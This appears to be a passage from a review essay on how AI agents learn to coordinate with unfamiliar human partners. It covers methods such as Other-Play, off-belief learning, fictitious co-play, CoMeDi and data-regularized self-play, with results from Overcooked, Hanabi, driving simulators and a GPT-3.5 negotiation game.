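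Other-Play also doesn't help when all the options are equally good. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* demonstrates this with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. With the colours and positions shuffled, no card stands out, so the players can match only by luck. The paper's solution is to show each agent which part of the scene its partner's neural network is attending to, so that the two can converge on a card during the game. This raised scores with unfamiliar agents. People can't send this signal, though an eye tracker might supply something similar.

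The larger difficulty with people is that they do have shared labels. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that people often ignore the solution Other-Play would find and instead settle on conventions shaped by their own circumstances and past interactions. Two friends who always pull the leftmost lever will keep doing so, and an Other-Play agent that joins them will score nothing.

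### Off-belief learning

Three of the researchers who developed Other-Play went on to remove private codes more thoroughly in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). A private code works because the listener knows the speaker's policy and can work backwards from a message to what the speaker must have seen. For a hint about a hidden card, the calculation is

P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(hint | card)

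where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the probability that the partner would give this hint if the card were the one in question, comes from the partner's policy. In self-play it can carry any code the two copies have developed.

Off-belief learning replaces the partner's policy in this calculation with a fixed policy, usually one that acts at random. The agent learns to play as though a random player had taken all past actions but both players will act sensibly from now on. Suppose a card is equally likely to be playable or not, and the partner gives a hint that fits both cases. A random player would have been just as likely to give the hint either way, so the probability that the card is playable stays at 50%, and the listener learns only the hint's literal meaning.

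To evaluate an action in training, the program draws new hidden cards from these literal probabilities and uses them to simulate the next turn. The new cards are unrelated to any secret meaning in the partner's earlier hints, so an agent cannot earn reward by relying on such a meaning.

This produces the level 1 agent described earlier, which takes hints almost literally. Level 2 then trains with level 1 instead of the random player. Level 1 gives hints because their literal content is useful, so it hints at playable cards more often than at others. Suppose a card has a 50% chance of being playable, and level 1 gives a certain hint 80% of the time when the card is playable and 20% of the time when it is not. After that hint, the chance that the card is playable is 80%. Level 2 therefore learns to treat the hint as a suggestion to play, much as human beginners do.

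Because each level follows from the one below, separate training runs end up with nearly the same conventions. This explains why most off-belief agents lost few points when they played with one another. People also rated the agents highly, which suggests that simulation alone can produce a Hanabi partner that people like. But the method depends on the rules of Hanabi, which fix what each hint literally means.

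### Practising with a pool of partners

Fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, accepts that agents will form arbitrary conventions and prepares the learner for many of them:

1. Train a number of agents separately by self-play, so that each develops its own habits.
2. Save several versions of each agent: the finished one and some from earlier in training, when it was less skilled.
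3. Freeze all of these versions, and train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from this pool in each game.

The new agent has to infer which partner it has from how the partner moves. The different agents stand in for people with different habits, and their earlier versions stand in for clumsy or inexperienced people. When Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier versions, their agent did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

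The researchers then tested the agent with more than 100 people in the five original Overcooked kitchens. It scored significantly higher than a self-play agent, a population agent and an agent trained with a model that imitated human players, and people preferred it to all three. This is the most direct evidence that simulated partners can replace human data. The comparison favoured simulation in one respect, because the imitation model had learned from only a few recorded games, while the researchers could easily add more simulated partners.

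The pool can also miss behaviour that is common among people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every agent in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. If a person puts a tomato in the pot, an agent trained with this pool adds onions and spoils the soup. Its training partners had taken different routes and had different levels of skill, but none had preferred tomato soup.

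### Partners with assumed biases

To produce such partners, Yu and colleagues give some simulated players a hidden reward of their own:

hidden reward = w₁ × (number of times event 1 happens) + w₂ × (number of times event 2 happens) + …

The designers choose the events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the program draws the weights w at random. A player with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes even when onions would earn the team more. The program trains each biased player with a partner rewarded only for the real score, then discards biased players that behave much like others. The final agent trains with a pool of 36 players, half of them biased and half trained on the real score with a bonus for variety.

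The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward under which it is part of an equilibrium. This is only a weak guarantee that the method can represent everyone, because a hidden reward of zero makes every policy equally good and so already satisfies the claim. The proof does not help designers find the rewards that people actually have.

In simulation, the method worked well on the problem it was designed for. Paired with a scripted player who only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent averaged 278 points in Distant Tomato, while agents from three other pool methods averaged 16 to 23.

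Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens, three from the 2019 study and two new ones with both onions and tomatoes. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as many points as possible. They preferred the agent trained with biased partners by a clear margin. The table shows average results from the scoring stage in the two new kitchens. One of these, Many Orders, has three pots, and a good team uses all three.

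| Agent's training partners | Many Orders: score | Many Orders: soups the agent took from the middle pot | Distant Tomato: score with people who preferred onions | Distant Tomato: tomatoes the agent correctly added to a started tomato soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 317 | 1.9 | 344 | 0 |
| Pool with a bonus for varied actions | 321 | 2.0 | 325 | 0 |
| Pool with a bonus for varied games | 324 | 1.3 | 335 | 0 |
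| Pool with biased partners | 383 | 5.6 | 340 | 1.4 |

Preparing the agent for biased partners raised its score in Many Orders and barely lowered it with people who cooked onions. In the three older kitchens, the agent was clearly better only in Counter Circuit, where it learned to pass onions over the counter. The groups were small, with about a dozen people per kitchen. None of the agents had learned from human data.

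Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, use the same kind of biased players to train an agent that adapts from one game to the next. They record games between each biased player and a partner trained specifically for it, then train a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the partner's moves from the recordings. With someone new, the agent starts with no record of earlier games and improves as it collects a few, without any change to its weights. Wang and colleagues report that people preferred it to the other agents they tested.

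### Conventions that clash

Agents can also differ in ways that don't affect how well they work together. A program that compares actions would treat two cooks as different if they took different routes to the same pot, even though they could cooperate well. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore counts two conventions as different only if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other. The paper's method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. It rewards each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalises it for scoring well with whichever earlier agent it works with best.

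An agent can cheat on this objective by learning a secret handshake. For example, it might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. If its partner is a copy of itself, the partner picks the plate up and the two cook as usual. If the partner ignores the plate, the agent stops cooking. The agent therefore scores badly with every earlier agent, even though it has learned no new way to divide the work.

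CoMeDi prevents this with a method Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. Some practice games begin with a random mix of moves by a copy of the agent and by a stranger. At an unannounced moment, the copy takes over for good, and the agent is rewarded for the rest of the game. A missed handshake no longer shows that the partner is a stranger, so an agent that sabotages the game loses points. In a simple test game, two players move along a beam, and stepping off ends the game with a large penalty. Agents trained without mixed-play stepped off in 16% of games with a stranger, while agents trained with it never did.

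For Overcooked, the researchers generated eight conventions and trained a final agent to imitate all of them while also scoring well with its own copy. They tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, the narrow loop, the average scores were:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi agent | 3.68 |
| Expert human player | 3.25 |
| Agent trained without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained with partners that act differently | 2.24 |
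| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

The lead over the other agents is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the lead over the expert is only just significant (p = 0.045).

Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of the eight conventions each person was following. Twenty of the 25 mostly followed the first, which was the one ordinary self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent got the lowest score, so a wrong convention cannot fully explain its failure with these people. No one followed a single convention throughout, and an agent that has practised only one will play badly whenever its partner departs from it, as Gessler and colleagues would expect. However, the estimate comes from games with the CoMeDi agent, and people may have adapted to how it plays.

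An agent trained with a pool of fixed partners learns to follow whatever its partner does, even when the partner could do something better. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a new chef, who could copy the kitchen's existing division of work or try a better one in the hope that the others will adapt. To teach agents to make this choice, they first group self-play agents into conventions according to how well they score together. They then train partners that can each adapt to some of the conventions but not all. An agent trained with these partners has to test what its partner can do, then lead or follow accordingly. With simulated partners that knew several conventions, this agent did better than agents trained by earlier methods.

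### When the number of conventions grows

Pools of self-play agents become less reliable when there are many conventions to cover. Kang and colleagues show this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, all equally good. The table gives average scores in this game. A score of 990 is nearly perfect.

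| Training method | With copies of itself | With agents from other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

Kang and colleagues' own method, state blocking, penalises simulated partners for coming close to randomly chosen situations, so they have to find other ways to do the task. The learner practises with these partners and with a copy of itself. Over time, the program blocks important situations less often, because a partner that isn't allowed to pick up a plate can't make soup.

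Forty people then played 60-second games in the five original Overcooked kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five, had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered, and got the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues did not test an agent trained with a clone of human players, so their experiment does not extend Strouse and colleagues' comparison with human data.

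### Varying the kitchen

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that trains only with a copy of itself, rather than with a pool of partners, but in a different kitchen each time. A program that can produce billions of kitchens generates them. The agent cannot memorise a route that works in one kitchen, so it has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of the other player's way. The researchers report that it did better with real people than the competing methods they tested.

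They also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, but their networks did not learn well from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a method called cross-environment co-play (CECP). They first train several agents by self-play on generated kitchens and save an early, a middle and a late version of each. They then freeze 18 of these versions and train a new agent to play with them, again on generated kitchens.

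The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step. To do this well, it must anticipate its partner's move as well as the effect of its own. Agents trained without this extra task scored clearly lower with partners from other training runs. In one situation in Coordination Ring, an agent with a skilled partner put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the other pot. With an unskilled partner, it went to the pot that already held two onions, so that at least one soup would cook.

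In the foraging task mentioned earlier, where two players must meet at the same goal, training in varied environments alone did not stop self-play agents from forming conventions. Moving the goals makes each habit less useful, but two copies of an agent can still agree on a rule that works for any position, such as always going to the goal on the left. When both the goals and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as CECP agents. Agents trained in a fixed environment, by self-play or fictitious co-play, failed when the goals moved.

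Zhang and colleagues then tested six agents with 73 people recruited online. Each person played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and had one short game with each agent. The agents came from fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, cross-environment cooperation, CECP, a pool with a bonus for varied actions, and a method that rewards agents for identifying their partner.

CECP scored significantly higher than the other five agents, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. None of the six agents had learned from human data, so the experiment shows which method worked best without it, but not whether adding it would have helped.

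The advantage is also hard to trace to varied partners alone. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, CECP's pool scored 0.30, below CoMeDi's 0.43 and close to the fictitious co-play pool's 0.31. The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably both contributed, but the researchers did not pair people with agents that lacked only one of these.

Rankings of these methods also change from one paper to the next. In Kang and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar agents, cross-environment cooperation scored slightly higher than fictitious co-play in Coordination Ring (175 against 166) but only about half as high in Counter Circuit (52 against 107). Yu and colleagues' version of fictitious co-play averaged 283 points with a human proxy in one position of Asymmetric Advantages, twice the best score previously published for any method. Training details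 can therefore affect scores as much as the choice of method.

### Driving

Self-play's largest success in a task shared with people is in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human data on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, in which it controlled all the cars. The policy beat earlier systems on three standard benchmarks, which include traffic situations recorded on real roads. In the researchers' own simulator, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

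Driving is partly a coordination game, since two cars that meet at a junction must agree on who goes first. But many of the conventions that self-play could not have discovered are already built into the simulator. Whether people drive on the left or the right is arbitrary, but the policy did not have to work out which, because the map marks the direction of each lane and the policy is rewarded for following it. The designers also penalised running red lights. They varied the rewards from car to car, so that some drove more aggressively than others, much as Yu and colleagues vary the preferences of their cooks.

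The tests were also easier in one way than cooperating with a person, because the other cars followed recorded paths or simple rules and no human driver was reacting to the policy or trying to predict it. The result is strong evidence that self-play can produce safe driving among human-like traffic when the designers supply the rules of the road, but weaker evidence about situations that drivers settle informally, such as who gives way in a narrow street.

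### What the designers supply

An agent trained without recordings of people still depends on what its designers know about them. Other-Play requires designers to list the game's symmetries. To create biased partners, designers must choose the events that people might care about, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge requires knowledge of the game. A designer who overlooked tomatoes would not have produced a partner who prefers them. Zhang and colleagues' generator varies the positions of onions, pots and serving counters and the orientation of the kitchen, so the agents practised in kitchens much like those in the tests.

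Designers may also guess wrongly how common each behaviour is. Sriraman and colleagues assume that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions their program finds. But among the people who played Coordination Ring with CoMeDi, 20 of 25 mostly followed the same convention. An agent prepared for all conventions equally performs somewhat worse with typical people in order to do better with unusual ones. Choosing a good balance requires some knowledge of how often people follow each convention.

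Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that inventing preferences for simulated partners builds in the designers' biases. They give their partners human limits instead. In their game, two players must land a spacecraft, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners take 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what they see and another 60 to 80 to press a key. They also miss changes in speed smaller than about 7% to 11%. Varying these limits makes the partners differ, though they all pursue the same reward.

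In preliminary tests, these partners played more like people than agents without limits did, and the agents trained with them matched the best of the other methods when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with people to test whether scores with simulated partners predict scores with real ones. The method still depends on human data, however, because the partners' limits come from decades of laboratory measurements of human reaction and perception. These measurements describe how people behave in general, so they are easier to obtain than recordings of people playing the game and can be used in more than one game.

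Human data can also influence an agent through testing. If researchers keep the version of their method that does best with a human proxy, the recordings used to build that proxy have affected the final agent, even though it never trained on them. The choice of Overcooked matters too, because a method that works there may fail in a game with hidden information, as several did in the redesigned kitchens of Gessler and colleagues.

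### Why none of this produces English

These methods do not solve the problem of language. Swapping the meanings of two words, as in the button game, leaves the reward unchanged, so it counts as a symmetry in Other-Play. If the program relabelled the words separately for each player, no word could have a fixed meaning, and agents could communicate only through features that relabelling does not change, such as the length of a message.

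Off-belief learning fails for a similar reason. A speaker that picks words at random is equally likely to say "ball" whatever it sees, so the listener learns nothing from the word and ignores it. In Hanabi, a random player's hint is still informative because the rules require it to be true, but English grammar has no rule that a speaker must use "ball" only for balls.

A pool of training partners would have to include one that speaks English, and self-play will almost certainly never produce one. Fictitious co-play scored less than a quarter as much with strangers as with its own copies when there were only 24 possible conventions, and even a ten-word vocabulary allows millions of them. An agent could instead learn to pick up a new code during a conversation, but the person would have to teach it every word. More varied environments would give agents more things to talk about, but no reason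 to prefer the English words for them.

Sriraman and colleagues use English and French as examples of two conventions. An agent that had trained with speakers of both could work out which one a new partner speaks and reply in it. But the training partners would have had to learn the languages from people. Simulation might still teach an agent how to use what it knows. The step from a literal hint to an implied request could in principle work with English sentences too, if a model trained on human text supplied their literal meanings.

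## How much human data is enough, and can recordings replace live play?

An agent cannot learn from simulation which of many equally good conventions people use, but it might learn this from a few recorded examples of their behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) found in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that as few as 20 observations can be enough if the group the agent will join already follows a settled convention. People follow conventions less consistently than that, and researchers have since tried small and large amounts of human data in driving, Hanabi and Overcooked.

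### Choosing a convention from a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich consider an agent that can practise in a simulator without limit before it joins a group. It also has a few observations of what members of the group did in particular situations, but too few to learn the group's behaviour by imitation. If that behaviour is an equilibrium, the agent can rule out every policy that isn't part of one, which leaves far fewer possibilities.

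Suppose the agent sees one car keeping right on one street. If it only imitates, it learns to keep right there and perhaps on similar streets. If it also practises in the simulator, it learns that cars crash unless they all keep to the same side, so it can infer from that one car that it should keep right on every street.

Finding every equilibrium and comparing it with the observations would take too long in most games. The method, called observationally augmented self-play, instead adds a term to the objective of ordinary self-play:

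average reward + λ × Σ ln π(a | s)

The sum runs over recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, so training also makes the recorded actions more probable. The number λ sets how much weight this gets.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's policy. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process ends at that convention. If the players change their starting policies to match the observations, the basin never shrinks, and some observations enlarge it. The proof assumes that the process always settles, and that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply does too.

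The proof uses the observations only to set the starting point, because holding agents to them throughout training can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all end up making the same choice. If one of them must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, since each scores 3 and would score only 1 by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich still kept λ constant in their experiments and did not run into this problem.

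They tested the method in three simulated games:

- **Traffic.** Ten cars drove around a grid. Separate runs of self-play settled on either the left or the right side of the road. With 20 observations, two per car, a new agent learned to drive on the same side as the nine cars it joined. Imitation alone failed with the same data.
- **Communication.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, which allows 6,840 different codes. Imitation was enough to train a speaker, but a listener trained by imitation did very badly even with hundreds of observations. Adding self-play gave good listeners with far fewer.
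- **Stag Hunt.** Two agents could collect plants alone for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting pays nothing until the partner hunts too. Agents that had observations of hunters often learned it.

The amount of data an agent needs depends on how many separate choices a convention contains. Driving on the right is one choice, so an agent can learn it by watching any car, but a vocabulary contains a choice for every word.

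All the partners in these tests were trained agents that followed a single convention. People make mistakes and switch between conventions, so their behaviour may not be an equilibrium. If it isn't, the agent can earn more reward by abandoning it. This may be why the Diplomacy agent that used human play only as a starting point drifted away from it, while Diplodocus, which was penalised throughout training for departing from human play, did not. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) therefore goes too far in stating that starting from recorded play "can only improve the likelihood" of learning the right policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved this only for games that meet their conditions.

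### Half an hour of driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of driving from a public dataset by the self-driving car company Waymo. They then trained agents by self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model. Because that model gives a probability for every action in any situation, the penalty also applies in situations missing from the recordings.

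The penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, the Diplomacy method, so it is largest when the agent stops doing what people often do.

The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 new scenes, either with copies of it driving every car or with it driving one car while the others followed their recorded paths. Agents trained without the penalty collided 8.9% of the time among copies and 27.3% of the time among recorded drivers. With the penalty, the rates were 6.4% and 14.7%. The clone collided about as often among recorded drivers (14.4%) but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the agent trained by self-play with the penalty.

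Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how the results change with the amount of human data. Their agents practised for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows collisions when the agent drove among recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes. It lists the collisions the agent caused separately, because a recorded car may drive into the agent from behind.

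| Human driving data | Imitation model: collisions it caused | Self-play agent: collisions it caused | Self-play agent: all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – | – |

With half an hour of human driving data, the self-play agent caused two thirds fewer collisions, and more data made little further difference. With only ten minutes, total collisions rose. The agents trained with human data also kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took longer to reach their destinations. Of the collisions they caused, 2% happened at over 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for agents trained without human data.

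The 30-minute figure doesn't count the maps or the cars' starting positions and destinations, which the simulator also took from Waymo's recordings. But the researchers did not have to write rewards for good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who used no human driving data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms, so in driving a little human data can replace much of the designers' work.

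### Thousands of Hanabi games

In Hanabi, the available evidence suggests that a few thousand human games help less than a good method that uses no human data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AH2AC2 benchmark, which limits how much human data developers can use. The team released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games from Hanab.live and withheld the rest of the collection they had used to build the human proxies that serve as test partners.

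The proxies began as clones, which often lost all three lives. When playing with copies of themselves, the clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. Further self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone, cut the rate of zero scores to less than 0.4%. The two-player proxies still predicted people's moves 63% of the time, only 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from.

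Developers can't download the proxies. They register their experiment in advance and get one set of 1,000 games through a server, so they can't adjust an agent to the test partners. The table shows average scores with the proxies.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | – |
| Trained with a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
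| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Written description of human conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Trained with a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Proxies with each other | All games | 22.8 | 20.9 |

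With two players, off-belief learning scored 1.6 points more than the best agent that used the released games. The agent trained with a clone of all the games scored even higher, but the test favoured it because its practice partner and the proxies had learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods use small sets of human games poorly. They did not test off-belief learning combined with the released games, so the two might still work better together. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from only 100 games.

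The clone of the released games predicted people's moves better than any other agent limited to the same data, yet it scored lowest. A model can predict most human moves correctly and still lose by making a few bad ones. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes a way to make better use of a clone when there is plenty of data, in this case about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena:

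1. Use piKL with several values of λ to simulate people of different skill levels, and train a model to imitate all of them.
2. Train an agent with this model as its partner, with a small penalty for choosing moves that people rarely make.
3. During play, simulate the results of each possible move to avoid serious mistakes, but otherwise stay close to the trained agent's choice.

Fifty-six people each played one game with this agent, one with an agent trained with an ordinary clone and no penalty, and one with a human expert they had never met. They played in random order and did not know who their partner was. The table shows the average scores, and only the first row includes the two complete newcomers.

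| People tested | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With the regularized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents did better overall than the human experts, though the margins of error are wide. Experts did far better with each other because they share a few well-known sets of conventions. The researchers point out that such players tend to use other websites, so the training data contained few of their games. The amount of data needed therefore also depends on whether it comes from the people the agent will meet.

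### Generating partners from recordings

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 20 to 50 recorded Overcooked games to decide which kinds of simulated partner an agent should practise with. Their method, GAMMA, trains two neural networks together. One compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that describes the player's style. The other uses this list and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Giving the second network a new list produces a new partner.

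The researchers first trained these networks on games between simulated agents, which are easy to produce. They then trained them further on the human games, calculated the average list for the human players, and generated practice partners with lists near that average. They used the human data to choose which part of a large range of simulated styles to concentrate on, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's method uses a few observations to choose between conventions.

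In tests with 80 people in two kitchens, this agent scored 60% and 43% higher than the best earlier method. Training the generator on human games alone helped in only one of the two kitchens. Training it on simulated games alone could also fail. One simulated population never used tomatoes, so the generator trained on it did not either, and the resulting agent did badly with people who wanted to make tomato soup.

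These results qualify those of Strouse and colleagues, whose agent trained with simulated partners beat one trained with a human clone. Liang and colleagues tested agents in two kitchens, and in the more complicated one, an agent trained with a human clone did better than agents trained directly with any of three simulated populations. Human data probably matters more when there are more ways to play, because a simulated population is then more likely to miss one that people use.

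### Do scores with stand-ins predict scores with people?

Most of these tests used recordings or human proxies in place of people. A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the agent does. A proxy responds, but it has only learned how people respond to one another. Researchers need live play to see how people respond to the agent.

An agent may do well with a stand-in for a human by exploiting the ways the stand-in differs from a person. The clone-trained Hanabi agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone it trained with but 16.7 with the 56 people. Some of the people were weaker players than the clone, so this comparison exaggerates the problem. Liang and colleagues still thought the risk serious enough to leave clone-trained agents out of their proxy tests and judge them only by their games with people.

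Recorded drivers don't react to what an agent does. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents only among recorded drivers, and these agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with recorded drivers but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. They may have learned to rely on other cars never reacting. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that tests with recordings can miss failures that would occur with drivers who react, and suggest that people could drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

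More varied test partners may better predict how agents perform with people. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compares several kinds of simulated partner in Overcooked. A specially generated, diverse set ranked training methods most nearly as results with people did, and in one kitchen the two rankings of five methods were identical. A correct ranking would help a researcher choose between methods, but it does not show how well even the best one works with people.

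The AH2AC2 proxies play better than ordinary clones, and Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies resemble people in how often they give hints and how much they know about the cards they play. The researchers have not yet tested the proxies with people, which they call the ultimate validation. Rankings based on the proxies are therefore good evidence about cooperation with skilled Hanab.live players, but weaker evidence about people in general.

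### What live play adds

Recordings of people playing together contain no examples of how people react to a strange partner. The Hanabi researchers warn that a clone's responses to new conventions are undefined, while a person who finds a partner's moves senseless may stop playing normally or quit. People may also treat a partner differently because it is a machine, as when they lied to CICERO more often than to each other. The lowest score in the two-player games released with AH2AC2 is 13, so these recordings also contain no games that ended with the loss of the third life.

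People can also make up for an agent's faults. Liang and colleagues note that a person may do most of the cooking, which hides the difference between a good agent and a bad one, so they also asked people to rate the agents. Participants liked agents that adapted to them and behaved predictably. One noticed that the agent had begun putting onions on the counter after the participant did.

Repeated games may show whether people and agents get better at working together. In a second Hanabi experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the clone-trained and the regularized agent. They averaged 21.2 points with the first and 22.2 with the second, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.097). In single games, experts had averaged 16.9 and 19.3. Scores may have been higher in the second experiment because the experts learned how the agents played, but they also knew which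 agent they were playing with and earned money for each point, and the single-game averages came from only 14 games each. The paper does not report how scores changed from game to game.

Agents can also adapt during live play. In the user study from *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022), agents played Overcooked with a person, adjusted their policies using only that person's actions, and played again. The researchers compared five kinds of policy, and the one they had expected to adapt best scored highest in the second game. But the person had also practiced by then, so a higher score in the second game would not by itself show that the agent had adapted.

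*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a better way to separate the two effects. Seven people each trained a robot's control program over 80 rounds of a cooperative game, with the program learning between rounds. The researchers then stopped the learning and had each person play with their own program and with four trained by others. If people did better with their own program than with the others, each pair would have developed a private convention, as two self-play agents do. Equal performance with all five would mean they had learned the game or a convention that other people also use. In a preliminary study, three of the trained programs matched the performance of two people playing together.

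Live training is practical only when an agent can learn from a few dozen games. The 56 people in the first Hanabi experiment each received a $40 or $80 gift card for three games. At that rate, having people play the 250,000 games that the researchers simulated to model human players would have cost more than $3 million. Studies in which people and agents adapt to each other are often very small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of this research, includes one with two participants and another with ten.

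## Do language models keep human conventions when they train on each other?

Language models such as GPT-5 learn many human conventions from human text before any other training, including what "ball" means and how people haggle. Earlier agents had to discover these conventions by self-play or learn them from records of the game. Researchers have asked whether learning them from text is enough for a model to cooperate with a partner it has never encountered, and whether training for reward makes the model lose them, as happened with Facebook's bots in 2017.

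### GPT-3.5 plays Deal or No Deal

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to Facebook's game about books, hats and balls and varied its reward. If X is a player's own points and Y is the partner's, each player receives

reward = X + λ × Y

At λ = 0 this is the original game, which the researchers call semi-competitive. At λ = 1 both players receive the total, so the game is fully cooperative, and at λ = −1 it is zero-sum.

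They trained GPT-3.5, the most capable model that OpenAI then let the public fine-tune. It saw the rules but no example dialogues, and training went as follows:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games.
2. The program keeps the dialogues that scored above average.
3. The model trains to imitate those dialogues.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds.

The model therefore imitated its own best games instead of people's, and nothing penalised it for departing from ordinary English. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers then played 1,175 games with the models and earned 20 cents per point. The table gives the main scores, and the share of games that ended in a deal before training and after ten rounds.

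| Game | Stage | Score with a copy | Score with people | Deals with a copy | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Before self-play | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Semi-competitive | After self-play | 5.8 | 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | Before self-play | 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Cooperative | After self-play | 12.1 | 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |

In 2017, reward training made Facebook's bots reach fewer deals with people. In this study, self-play made deals with people far more common, and most of the gain in score carried over to human partners.

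However, GPT-3.5 played very badly before self-play. It invented items, contradicted itself and submitted proposals that the game rejected, and self-play mostly taught it to follow the rules. In semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, its scores did not rise with further rounds of training (a correlation of −0.04). The trained model did about as well with people as Facebook's 2017 imitation bot, which averaged 4.7 points and also made deals in 76.5% of conversations, though the two experiments paid their workers differently. GPT-3.5 reached this level without any human dialogues from the game, while the 2017 bot needed 5,808.

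A small amount of human data worked about as well as self-play. After training on 300 human dialogues, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 points with people before any self-play. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly to 5.5.

In the semi-competitive game, the model's dialogues became shorter and the number of different words in 500 games fell. Liao and colleagues suggest that pairs who argued for too long tended to lose track and fail, so the filter removed their games. People still understood the narrower vocabulary. A smaller vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of drift from human conventions, since a bargainer can manage with a few ordinary phrases.

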